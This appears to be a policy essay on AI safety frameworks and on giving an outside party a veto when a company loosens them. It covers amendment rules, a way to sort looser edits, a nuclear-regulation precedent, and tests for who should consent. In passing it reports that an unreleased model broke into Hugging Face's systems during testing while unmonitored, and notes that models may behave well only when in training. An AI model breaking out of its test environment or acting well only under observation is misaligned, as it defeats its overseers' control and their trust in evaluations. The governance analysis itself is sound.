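# Choosing an Outside Party to Consent When an AI Company Loosens Its Safety Framework

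## How safety frameworks are changed today

A safety framework is a company's published rules for dealing with severe risks from its frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. It lists the dangers the company will watch for, how capable a model must be before each danger counts as serious, and the safeguards the company will then put in place. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

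The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates how a safety framework works. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Before a release, staff test the model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the remaining risk. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need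 them during development. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers of its current models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

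Revisions are frequent. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework, five of them between late February and early July 2026. Some changes tightened the framework and others loosened it. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) records that version 3.2 increased outside scrutiny by letting the company's oversight trust request external reviews of Risk Reports. Version 2.2, in May 2025, loosened a security standard by amending a footnote to widen the class of insiders it did not have to protect against. The October 2024 version is harder to classify. Anthropic had just finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version lengthened the interval to six months on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. That reasoning may well be right, but the company was relaxing a deadline it had just missed, and nobody outside was in a position to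 ask whether four months would have been enough.

### Who can amend the text

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, propose changes to it. The board then approves the changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic promises to publish the new text, with a record of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect.

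Anthropic's board must consult the trust on amendments to the policy, but it does not need the trust's agreement. Under the same policy, the trust must approve the choice of external reviewers, and both the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic chose not to give the trust a similar veto over amendments. These approval rights are themselves terms of the policy, so the board could remove them after only consulting the trust.

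OpenAI's rule concentrates the power further, because on paper one person can loosen the *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process, where the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and may decide without the group; OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions after they are made, and the board can reverse them.

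OpenAI follows a different procedure for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Various executives and the Safety Advisory Group may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but OpenAI does not require either body to approve them.

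Google DeepMind could likewise revise the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, without any outside body's agreement.

### From notice to consent

An outsider can have any of four roles when a company changes its framework. The roles differ in what the company remains free to do.

| Role | What the outsider has | What the company can still do | Nearest existing case |
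|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | The new text, before or after it takes effect | Anything it likes | Readers of the companies' public change logs |
| Consulted | A hearing before the decision | Go ahead over an objection | The LTBT, on changes to Anthropic's policy |
| Reviewing publicly | Inside information and the freedom to publish a judgement | Go ahead, at some cost to its reputation | Anthropic's external reviewers, who assess Risk Reports but not amendments |
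| Consenting | A decision the change cannot take effect without | Win the outsider over, or keep the old rule | Nobody, at Anthropic or OpenAI |

How useful notice of a change is depends on what the company discloses. Anthropic's log entry for version 3.3 describes a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, made "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader cannot tell from that description whether the threshold was raised or lowered. An expert could find out from the marked-up comparison that Anthropic also publishes, but doing so might take an afternoon.

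Public review is the newest of these roles. Anthropic gives a reviewer the Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days and does not restrict what they say, except to protect confidential information. The reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. A later consent arrangement could borrow several of these terms. But the full process is compulsory only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits so much that outsiders cannot judge it, or when the trust asks for a review. The reviewer may also finish after the decision under review has been made. Anthropic hopes to schedule the public review before the board's and trust's own reviews, but has not yet committed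 to doing so.

The law gives outsiders little more than notice, the first of these roles. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's own procedure likewise commits it to publishing changes and reasons within 30 days of the update. A company can therefore work under looser rules for a month before the public hears of it, which makes the statute weaker on timing than Anthropic's voluntary promise. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on publication and gives no state office a veto over a revised framework.

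The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, adds a regulator to the list of recipients. Signatories must explain each update in a change log and give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. With the full text, the AI Office can question a developer more closely than the public can with a redacted version, but by then the change has already been made. None of these three regimes requires a developer to get anyone's agreement before loosening its framework.

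The legal duty to publish and explain changes may also leave out a company's voluntary commitments. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53. It keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic draws a similar line, noting in its policy that it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents. By the companies' own division, the duty applies to the compliance documents, so a company could weaken its more ambitious voluntary promises without triggering it. A court or regulator might read the statute more broadly, but someone drafting a consent rule should not count on that, so the rule has to name the documents it covers.

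### OpenAI's competitor clause

The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 includes a passage on "marginal risk" that allows OpenAI to loosen its own requirements. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must also assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

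The clause makes some sense, because restricting one more copy of a dangerous capability may protect very few people if the capability is already freely available elsewhere. The problem is that OpenAI applies the conditions itself. It confirms the rival's conduct, assesses the overall risk, and decides whether its own safeguards are still better than the rival's. The last condition is also easy to meet when the rival's safeguards are weak. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, with almost nothing to stop misuse. OpenAI could then cut its safeguards a great deal and still be more protective than the rival, so almost the only remaining restraint would be its own assessment of the overall risk.

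When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it also considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. That part of the framework does not require a public acknowledgement.

The 2025 revision loosened the framework in other places and tightened it in some. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) led with the removal of mass manipulation the next day. OpenAI also made AI self-improvement its own category and added safeguards against models that act against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this treatment of misalignment much better than the old version's, and the structure more sensible. But the review also found that OpenAI had not stated how much assurance its safeguards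 must provide, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), committed the company to "evolve" the framework so that it connects monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It also said that OpenAI intended to involve external organisations, but did not specify their role.

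OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical under the threshold as worded in 2025, and it released the model on 3 September. It justified the release by citing its own safeguards and did not invoke a rival's behaviour. The announced rewrite has therefore not visibly changed the clause, and the April 2025 wording is the latest that OpenAI is known to have adopted.

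In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not published an update when it released Astra. It described the safeguards it now thought necessary for such a model in blog posts and in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day. These safeguards look substantial and include stricter isolation of research systems, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and an alignment test that can block internal use. But the company in effect decided what the Critical standard required while applying it to a finished product. Because it did so without amending the framework, a right to consent to amendments would not have applied.

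### The case for outside consent

The argument for giving an outsider a veto over loosening runs roughly like this.

1. A framework is useful to outsiders only if it changes what the company does when keeping to it is expensive. In easy times the company would probably have behaved the same way without one.
2. The expensive moments are also the ones when the company has most reason to loosen. A launch is close, a model has just crossed a threshold, or a rival has shipped first.
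3. If the company can amend alone, the people deciding at that moment whether to keep the promise are the same people who can change it.
4. The framework is then good evidence of what the company intends now and poor evidence of what it will do under pressure.
5. Publicity makes loosening more costly but does not prevent it, and it often arrives afterwards.
6. A competent party that is not under the same pressure, and whose agreement the change needs, would separate the decision to keep the promise from the power to rewrite it.

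Steps 3 and 4 are nearly matters of logic, but step 2 is a claim about behaviour, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic's missed deadline supports it slightly. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 does not fit it well. With a flagship model waiting, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It also extended a monitoring system that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. No outsider had to agree to any of this. The break-in was public and embarrassing, so it seems that for once the pressure favoured caution. Step 2 should therefore be narrowed to the claim that commercial pressure will sometimes push towards loosening, and that outsiders cannot know in advance when it will succeed.

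The same episode suggests a reason to require outside consent even when no one's motives are in doubt. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to the chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Companies make honest mistakes about their own models, and an outside party might catch some of them if it knows enough. Whether any candidate knows enough is a separate question.

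For step 5, the competitor clause is a fair test of what publicity achieves. The press and outside reviewers scrutinized the 2025 revision within days, but OpenAI was still using that text when it released Astra nearly seventeen months later. Criticism did not remove the freedom the clause gave the company, though it may have affected how the company used that freedom, which is hard to observe.

### The main objection

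The obvious objection to requiring outside consent is that companies would make firm promises about very little. A chief executive who can withdraw a commitment next year will sign an ambitious one today. If withdrawal needs an outside party's permission, lawyers will cut the commitment down to what the company is sure it can deliver, fill it with exceptions, or move it to a document the rule does not cover.

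Anthropic's current policy supports this objection. The company writes that it cannot commit unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends for the industry, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It puts its more demanding aims into the recommendations and the Roadmap, where missing them breaks no hard commitment. A company that takes the difference between a promise and a goal seriously would do this, and a consent rule would make that difference greater.

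A slow or timid outside party could also make the opposite mistake, keeping unworkable rules in force long after everyone who understood them wanted them removed. Early frameworks contained such rules. Anthropic's first framework called for evaluations with a safety margin defined by a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later found that its methods could not support confident predictions of that kind. OpenAI came to regard one of its original methods for testing safeguards as flawed.

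A company that needs consent can still loosen its framework if it has a good reason. It has to explain that reason to an outside party that can refuse, and it can go ahead if the explanation holds up. The company loses time and the option of loosening for reasons it could not defend to an informed listener. Promises that a company would make only if it kept that option gave outsiders little assurance anyway. The risk of unworkable rules is a fair objection to a bad outside party, and a reason to require a competent one that answers by a deadline. If the requirement applied only to loosening, companies could still tighten their frameworks overnight, as OpenAI did in August.

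A stronger answer is that companies might get something in return. Borrowers routinely accept conditions that only the lender can waive in exchange for a cheaper loan. Similarly, an AI developer might gain credibility with its rivals. Anthropic has committed to following its industry-wide recommendations more closely where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It has little reason for that confidence if a rival's chief executive can rewrite the rival's framework at will, and more if changes need an outsider's consent. If several companies accepted such a rule together, each could promise more, whereas the objection predicts they would promise less. Nobody has tried this, so the argument rests only on reasoning about incentives.

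The objection still mostly holds when a single company accepts a veto voluntarily, because that company can write a next framework that commits it to less. Minimum contents fixed by law would limit this, though perhaps by less than one would hope. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, and a closely related category, "harmful manipulation", now appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy regulators. But OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory, warns that the tiers may change substantially, and doubts that testing before release is the best way to address it. The new framework therefore does not yet contain a commitment on manipulation that is firm enough for an outsider to defend.

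## Which changes need consent, and how to test who should give it

An outside party can defend only the commitments a company has made, so a consent rule has to start with a list of them. The rule also needs a way to identify edits that loosen the framework, since many edits are harmless and some make it stricter. If a company needed permission for every edit, it would revise the framework less often, and the outside party would spend its time reviewing trivial changes.

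### A procedure for sorting changes

1. Compare the complete old and new texts, including footnotes, definitions, appendices and any other document the framework relies on.
2. Write out each altered commitment in full: what the company must do, for which models, by when, and who checks.
3. Ask whether the company could now do anything that would have broken the old text. If it could, mark the change looser.
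4. If it could not, ask whether the new text forbids anything the old one allowed. If so, mark the change tighter, and otherwise neutral.
5. Let tighter changes take effect at once and neutral ones after a short check. Hold looser ones until the outside party agrees.

Let P(old) and P(new) be the sets of actions the company may take under the old and new texts. A change is neutral if the two sets are equal, tighter if P(new) is a proper subset of P(old), and looser in every other case. So a change that forbids some things and newly permits others counts as looser. The company cannot use a stronger testing rule to offset a weaker security rule at this stage, though it can mention the testing rule when it asks for consent.

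If the old text had two reasonable readings, the sorter should use the stricter one. Otherwise, a company could loosen its framework by settling every ambiguity in its own favour. The sorter should also compare each new version with the last one the outside party accepted, so that a series of small changes cannot add up to a large one that nobody approved.

The procedure does not protect promises that are too vague to break. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. They found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as pausing development. A company that deletes a statement that it "may consider" a pause gains no new freedom, so the sorter would have to mark the deletion neutral.

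### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear regulators have sorted changes in this way since the early 1980s. Each reactor operator licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written programmes for quality assurance, security and emergencies. Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations sets the rules for changing these programmes at existing plants. Paragraph (a), as quoted in NRC (1999), lets an operator revise its quality assurance programme by itself "provided the change does not reduce the commitments" that the NRC previously accepted. Paragraphs (p) and (q) set similar conditions for security and emergency plans.

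A newer section for plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's recent alternative licensing route, lists the three conditions together. Under eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, as the text stood in July 2026, an operator needs prior approval to reduce a quality assurance commitment or to make a security plan or an emergency plan less effective. A change makes an emergency plan less effective if it leaves the operator less able to perform a necessary function in a radiological emergency. An operator who thinks a change would not do this may make it without prior approval, but must keep an analysis proving it and send the NRC a report within 30 days of the change.

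Applying the "commitments" test means comparing two texts, while applying the "effectiveness" test means predicting what would happen in an accident. The first suits AI frameworks better, because the outside party is there to decide whether a change makes things more dangerous. If the need for consent depended on effectiveness, a company could avoid seeking it for nearly any change by concluding that the change did no harm.

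The two tests also use different baselines. The NRC measures a quality assurance change against the description it accepted. But it defines an emergency plan to include changes the operator has already made without approval, so each small cut is measured against a plan that earlier cuts have already reduced. An AI company's safety framework should use the quality assurance baseline.

The NRC has also dealt with the complaint that such a rule catches trivial changes. In 1995 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned for freedom to make a broader range of changes. The NRC responded in 1999 by naming six types of change that it considered administrative and routine. The Part 53 text also lists six. For instance, an operator may replace specific job titles with generic ones or delete text that duplicates a standard it already follows. It may also reorganise if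 quality assurance staff keep enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule. An outside party for AI could draw up a similar list after about a year of decisions.

The analogy is limited because an NRC reviewer can check a revised plan against published standards that every plan must meet, while AI frameworks have few such standards. The NRC may also be about to relax its own rules. NRC's undated proposal *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* would have dropped the effectiveness test for emergency plans and relied on inspections after the fact. A much larger proposal from July 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give operators more freedom over several kinds of change, and Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists emergency-plan changes among them. The NRC's chairman told reporters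 to expect a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. Whether or not that proposal is adopted, four decades of practice are decent evidence that companies and a regulator can tell a reduced commitment from an administrative edit.

### Hard cases from Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic's changelog is useful for practice because the company publishes its reasons along with its changes. The table applies the procedure to nine entries, most of them awkward.

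| Change | How Anthropic described it | Sort | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: testing interval goes from three months to six | Avoids rushed testing | Looser | The company may wait longer between tests |
| October 2024: a lower security standard stops covering distillation, the copying of a model by training on its outputs | "Clarified" | Looser | A protection is gone |
| March 2025: no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Part of a "clarifying" update | Looser | The company may reach a level before defining tests for the next |
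| May 2025: more insiders fall outside a security standard | "Minor revision" | Looser | The company need not defend against them |
| April 2026: the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it | Clarification | Neutral | It could do so before |
| April 2026: the oversight trust may request external reviews | New power for the trust | Tighter | The company must comply |
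| May 2026: new wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons | Tracks the threat better | Looser until shown otherwise | Parts of a threshold can move in opposite directions |
| July 2026: narrower reading of the automated-research threshold | Revised after further discussion | Looser | Fewer situations count as crossing it |
| July 2026: the company must disclose redactions in public Risk Reports | New requirement | Tighter | It could previously leave them unmarked |

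The May 2025 footnote clearly loosened the framework. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, its package of protections for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. After the change, it excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from a theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is respectable, and an outside party might well have agreed to the change.

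It would also have wanted to know about the timing, since Anthropic first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4, eight days after the change. A late change can be honest, because people often understand a risk better once the model is in front of them. But a company might also make a late change because it has found that it can't meet the standard, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies. The timing therefore matters to the consent decision but not to the sorting, which depends only on the text.

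Anthropic's reason for the longer testing interval was that rushed tests are worse, and an outside party could have checked that. The same version of its policy also required the company to make a positive case that a model was well short of a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. Someone judging the changes together might call them an improvement. The sorter should still send the longer interval for consent, and the outside party could then have asked for a compromise, such as running the full set of tests every six months and a short set every three.

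A reworded threshold is harder to classify because it has several parts. In the current text, a model crosses the line for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do, from start to finish, what would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a drafter changes "significantly help" to "substitute for a specialist" and also lowers the amount of harm required. The first edit makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier. The practical test, which a lawyer could not run alone, is whether any of a range of real and imagined models would cross the old threshold but not the new one.

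Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a clarification can loosen a policy. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic later explained that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and version 3.1 settled on the first meaning. In the company's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If research has diminishing returns, researchers could be twice as productive long before capabilities improved twice as fast, so Anthropic chose the higher bar. Its public page described the update as a clarification that left the substance largely unchanged, but the log inside the policy mentions "some substantive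 changes".

Version 3.4 also settled whether AI crosses the threshold when it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, and AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without such tools, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect acceleration and here the old trend continues. That position is coherent, but crossing the threshold is also one of the conditions that make an external review compulsory, and it can oblige Anthropic to delay development if it has a clear lead. Narrowing the threshold therefore postpones outside scrutiny, which is a reason for an outsider to see the change first.

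### Who does the sorting

The company should draft the list, since it knows why each sentence changed, but the outside party should decide the final version. If the company's own labels were final, the company could avoid asking for consent by calling a change neutral. This could happen without bad faith, because people who have spent months on a revision will naturally think of an edit they consider harmless as a clarification. Anthropic used words like "minor" or "clarify" for three of the changes marked looser in the table, and it published its reasons for all three.

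Public summaries can also omit things. Anthropic's web page on the March 2025 version lists the new thresholds and a new commitment to reconsider them regularly. It doesn't mention that the company dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, which appears only in the change log inside the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments seem to have weakened over time. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without change logs and reasons. Anthropic's two accounts suggest that even with a log, someone has to read the full comparison of the old and new versions.

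The company could send the outside party the marked-up text, its proposed sorting and a sentence of reasoning for every change it considers neutral. The outside party would then have perhaps ten working days to move items to the list of loosening changes. Tightening changes need not wait, but if one turns out to have loosened something, the old wording should apply again until the outside party has decided. The NRC can let operators sort their own changes because it inspects their records afterwards and can penalise them, but an outside party without those powers has to see the list beforehand.

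### Four tests for the outside party

Consent is worth having only if the body giving it can refuse and knows when it should. Four tests help show whether a candidate meets both conditions, and most of the evidence is in contracts, budgets and staff lists.

| Test | Meaning | What to look at | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | It can refuse without losing income, office, access or prospects | Who appoints, pays and removes its members, and who sets its remit | The company could end the arrangement after a refusal |
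| Expertise | It can judge for itself whether a change raises risk | Whether its staff have repeated a company's analysis | It can only check that the paperwork is complete |
| Liability exposure | What it loses in law or money by deciding wrongly | Who can sue, on what grounds, for how much, and who would really pay | The company has agreed to cover its losses |
| Capture risk | How likely its decisions are to drift towards the companies' interests | Staff moving to and from the companies, and its record of refusals | Years of consent with no published reasons |

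Independence requires more than owning no shares in the company. Anthropic's criteria for its external reviewers also cover family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, and apply to both the reviewers and their superiors. The income criterion is weaker, because a firm that earned nine-tenths of its revenue from Anthropic and similar companies would not depend on them "entirely" and could pass. A better test for a body with a veto is whether it could still pay its staff after losing its largest AI client.

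The power to narrow a body's remit is easy to overlook. The NRC has an independent committee of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress established by law. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule concentrating the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, to meet licensing deadlines in a presidential order. The committee's chairman welcomed the rule, and it may be a sensible use of scarce experts. Still, the committee will review less without any reactor company having had to influence its members. Whoever appoints a consenting body for AI should check who could narrow its remit.

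The most convincing sign of expertise is that a candidate's staff have repeated the analysis of a company's raw results and found a mistake. Checking compliance is a different skill. Stelling and colleagues make this distinction when they score audits, noting that Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures worked. Anthropic asks more of the reviewers of its Risk Reports, who should understand how evaluations can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is in training. Among the changelog cases, the insider footnote needs a security specialist, the weapons threshold a biologist, and the research threshold someone who knows how to measure AI progress. Few organisations employ all three, so a candidate should at least have the money and authority to hire them.

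### Why liability cuts both ways

Liability is the least intuitive of the tests, because more of it is not always better. A simple model helps. Suppose a body thinks a change has probability *p* of leading to serious harm. If it consents and the harm happens, it loses *C*. Any refusal costs it *D* in lost business, and if the change was in fact safe, the company can also recover *W* for the delay. A body that cared only about money would consent when

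*p* × *C* < *D* + (1 − *p*) × *W*,

which is to say whenever *p* is below (*D* + *W*) / (*C* + *W*).

In an invented example, a harmful change costs society $10 billion, and refusing a safe one wastes $10 million. Society should then want the body to refuse whenever *p* exceeds about 0.1%. If the body loses $100 million for a bad consent and $1 million in business for a refusal, and faces no claim for delay, its cut-off is 1%, so it accepts changes ten times as risky as society would. If its liability is capped at $1 million, the cut-off rises to 100% and it consents to everything. If its liability stays at $100 million but it loses no business by refusing, the cut-off falls to zero and it refuses any change that carries any risk.

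A body can also decline to answer. If each consent carries a 0.5% risk of a $100 million liability, consenting costs the body $500,000 on average. For a $200,000 fee, a sensible firm would either refuse the work or hedge its answer so heavily that it was useless as consent.

The formula leaves out conscience and reputation, so it isn't suitable for setting a real figure. It does show that the losses on each side matter together. It also shows that lawsuits have a limited effect, because a body with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, whether the harm is $10 million or $10 billion. For the largest harms, which are the reason for having frameworks, liability will be too small for almost any candidate unless someone with much more money backs it.

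### Capture is not the same as dependence

A body that depends on the companies is vulnerable from its first day, and this is visible in its contract. Capture develops over time and shows in the body's decisions. Even a body with secure funding and fixed terms can come to see things as the companies do. Dependence doesn't always lead to capture, since a body that lives on the companies' fees may go on refusing them for years.

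The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Firms organise to influence a rule because each has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has too little at stake to organise. Consent decisions about AI have the same imbalance. A footnote about insiders may determine whether a company can launch on time, yet hardly anyone outside the company will read it.

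In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that scholars were too quick to diagnose capture. They wanted evidence that decisions had shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry had acted to cause the shift. They also separated strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still helps but less than it should. A weakly captured outside party might therefore still stop the worst changes. In the same book, James Kwak described cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the outlook of people they admire or see as their own kind. In a field as small as AI safety, this seems more likely than bribery.

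The nuclear rules show how hard it is to diagnose regulatory capture. The industry asked for more freedom to change its programmes in 1995 and got some of it in 1999, and the NRC is now proposing to give it more. Stigler would probably have recognised this as capture. The history proves little by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because decades of operating experience might justify simpler rules, and the latest push came openly from the president.

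A record of refusals needs similar care, because a body that has never refused may be captured, or the companies may have learned to bring it only changes they can defend. Withdrawn and amended requests help distinguish these explanations, so the body should publish them along with its reasons. A stronger check would be for a second panel to decide a sample of old cases without knowing the outcome. If the panel refuses many changes that the body accepted, and the gap widens from year to year, the body may have become more lenient. Staff movement is an earlier warning, particularly if people who handled a company's requests join that company within a year or two.

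### Where the tests conflict

The hardest conflict is between expertise and independence. The people best able to judge a change to a framework have usually worked at an AI company, hope to work at one, or need a company's permission to study its unreleased models. If they lose access to those models, their knowledge goes out of date within months. Anthropic writes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the outside reviews it wants, which suggests that the pool of suitable reviewers is small.

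Protecting one quality tends to weaken another. A two-year ban on joining an AI company after leaving the body would reduce the risk of capture but put off many of the researchers worth hiring. Heavy personal liability would make members careful, but it would drive people away, starting with those who have other offers. A charity with an endowment and no clients might be very independent but have almost nothing to lose in court.

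Adding up each candidate's scores on the tests would be a mistake, because great expertise does not make up for a body's inability to refuse, and neither does a large insurance policy. It makes more sense to set a minimum for independence and for expertise, and to compare liability and capture risk only among the candidates that meet both. A lack of expertise is usually easier to fix than a lack of independence. An independent body with a budget and a guaranteed right of access can hire specialists for a particular decision, including academics and people who have left the industry. Hiring does not fix a body's dependence on the companies, because they could still withdraw its income or its access to the models.

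## Government safety institutes and other public authorities

Taxpayers fund public bodies, so an AI company can't punish one for a refusal by taking its business elsewhere. Government is therefore an obvious place to look for a consenting party, and three existing bodies come closest to the role. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The United States soon created its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name matches the language of *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a presidential order of 29 September.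 The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

### Legal powers in late 2026

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Administrative decision, with no statute of its own | Administrative decision, with no statute of its own | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
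| Money and staff | About $15 million a year | Almost six times CAISI's money and over three times its staff | Commission budget; about 140 staff planned in 2024 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand documents and access |
| Power to block a model | None | None | Can order its restriction or withdrawal in the EU |
| Right to approve framework changes | None | None | None |

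CAISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons among CAISI's tasks, but no power to approve anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, a third of it from a government loan, and adds that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to listen to it.

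In June 2026 export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the president's June order on AI security had also assigned classified testing of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency rather than CAISI, and let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers.

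The British institute has no regulatory powers either, though it has more influence inside its government. Regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre use its findings in their work. A company that disliked the institute's judgement on one model could still refuse it access to the next.

The AI Office is in a different legal position because the AI Act lets the Commission use it to demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough, to evaluate the model through an interface or the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

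If a developer raised its threshold for biological weapons, the AI Office would receive the new text under the EU's code of practice. The office could investigate and press the developer to restore the old protection. But its objection would come after the change, and the developer could keep the looser rule for models it did not offer in Europe. A developer that expects an objection still has a reason to ask the office informally first, so the office may already have some of the influence of a consenting party.

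### Independence from companies and from ministers

The companies do not pay for any of these bodies, but ministers can change the institutes' remits. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the federal government. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it". Britain had renamed its institute that February. Ministers focused it on security threats and crime, and announced that it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech.

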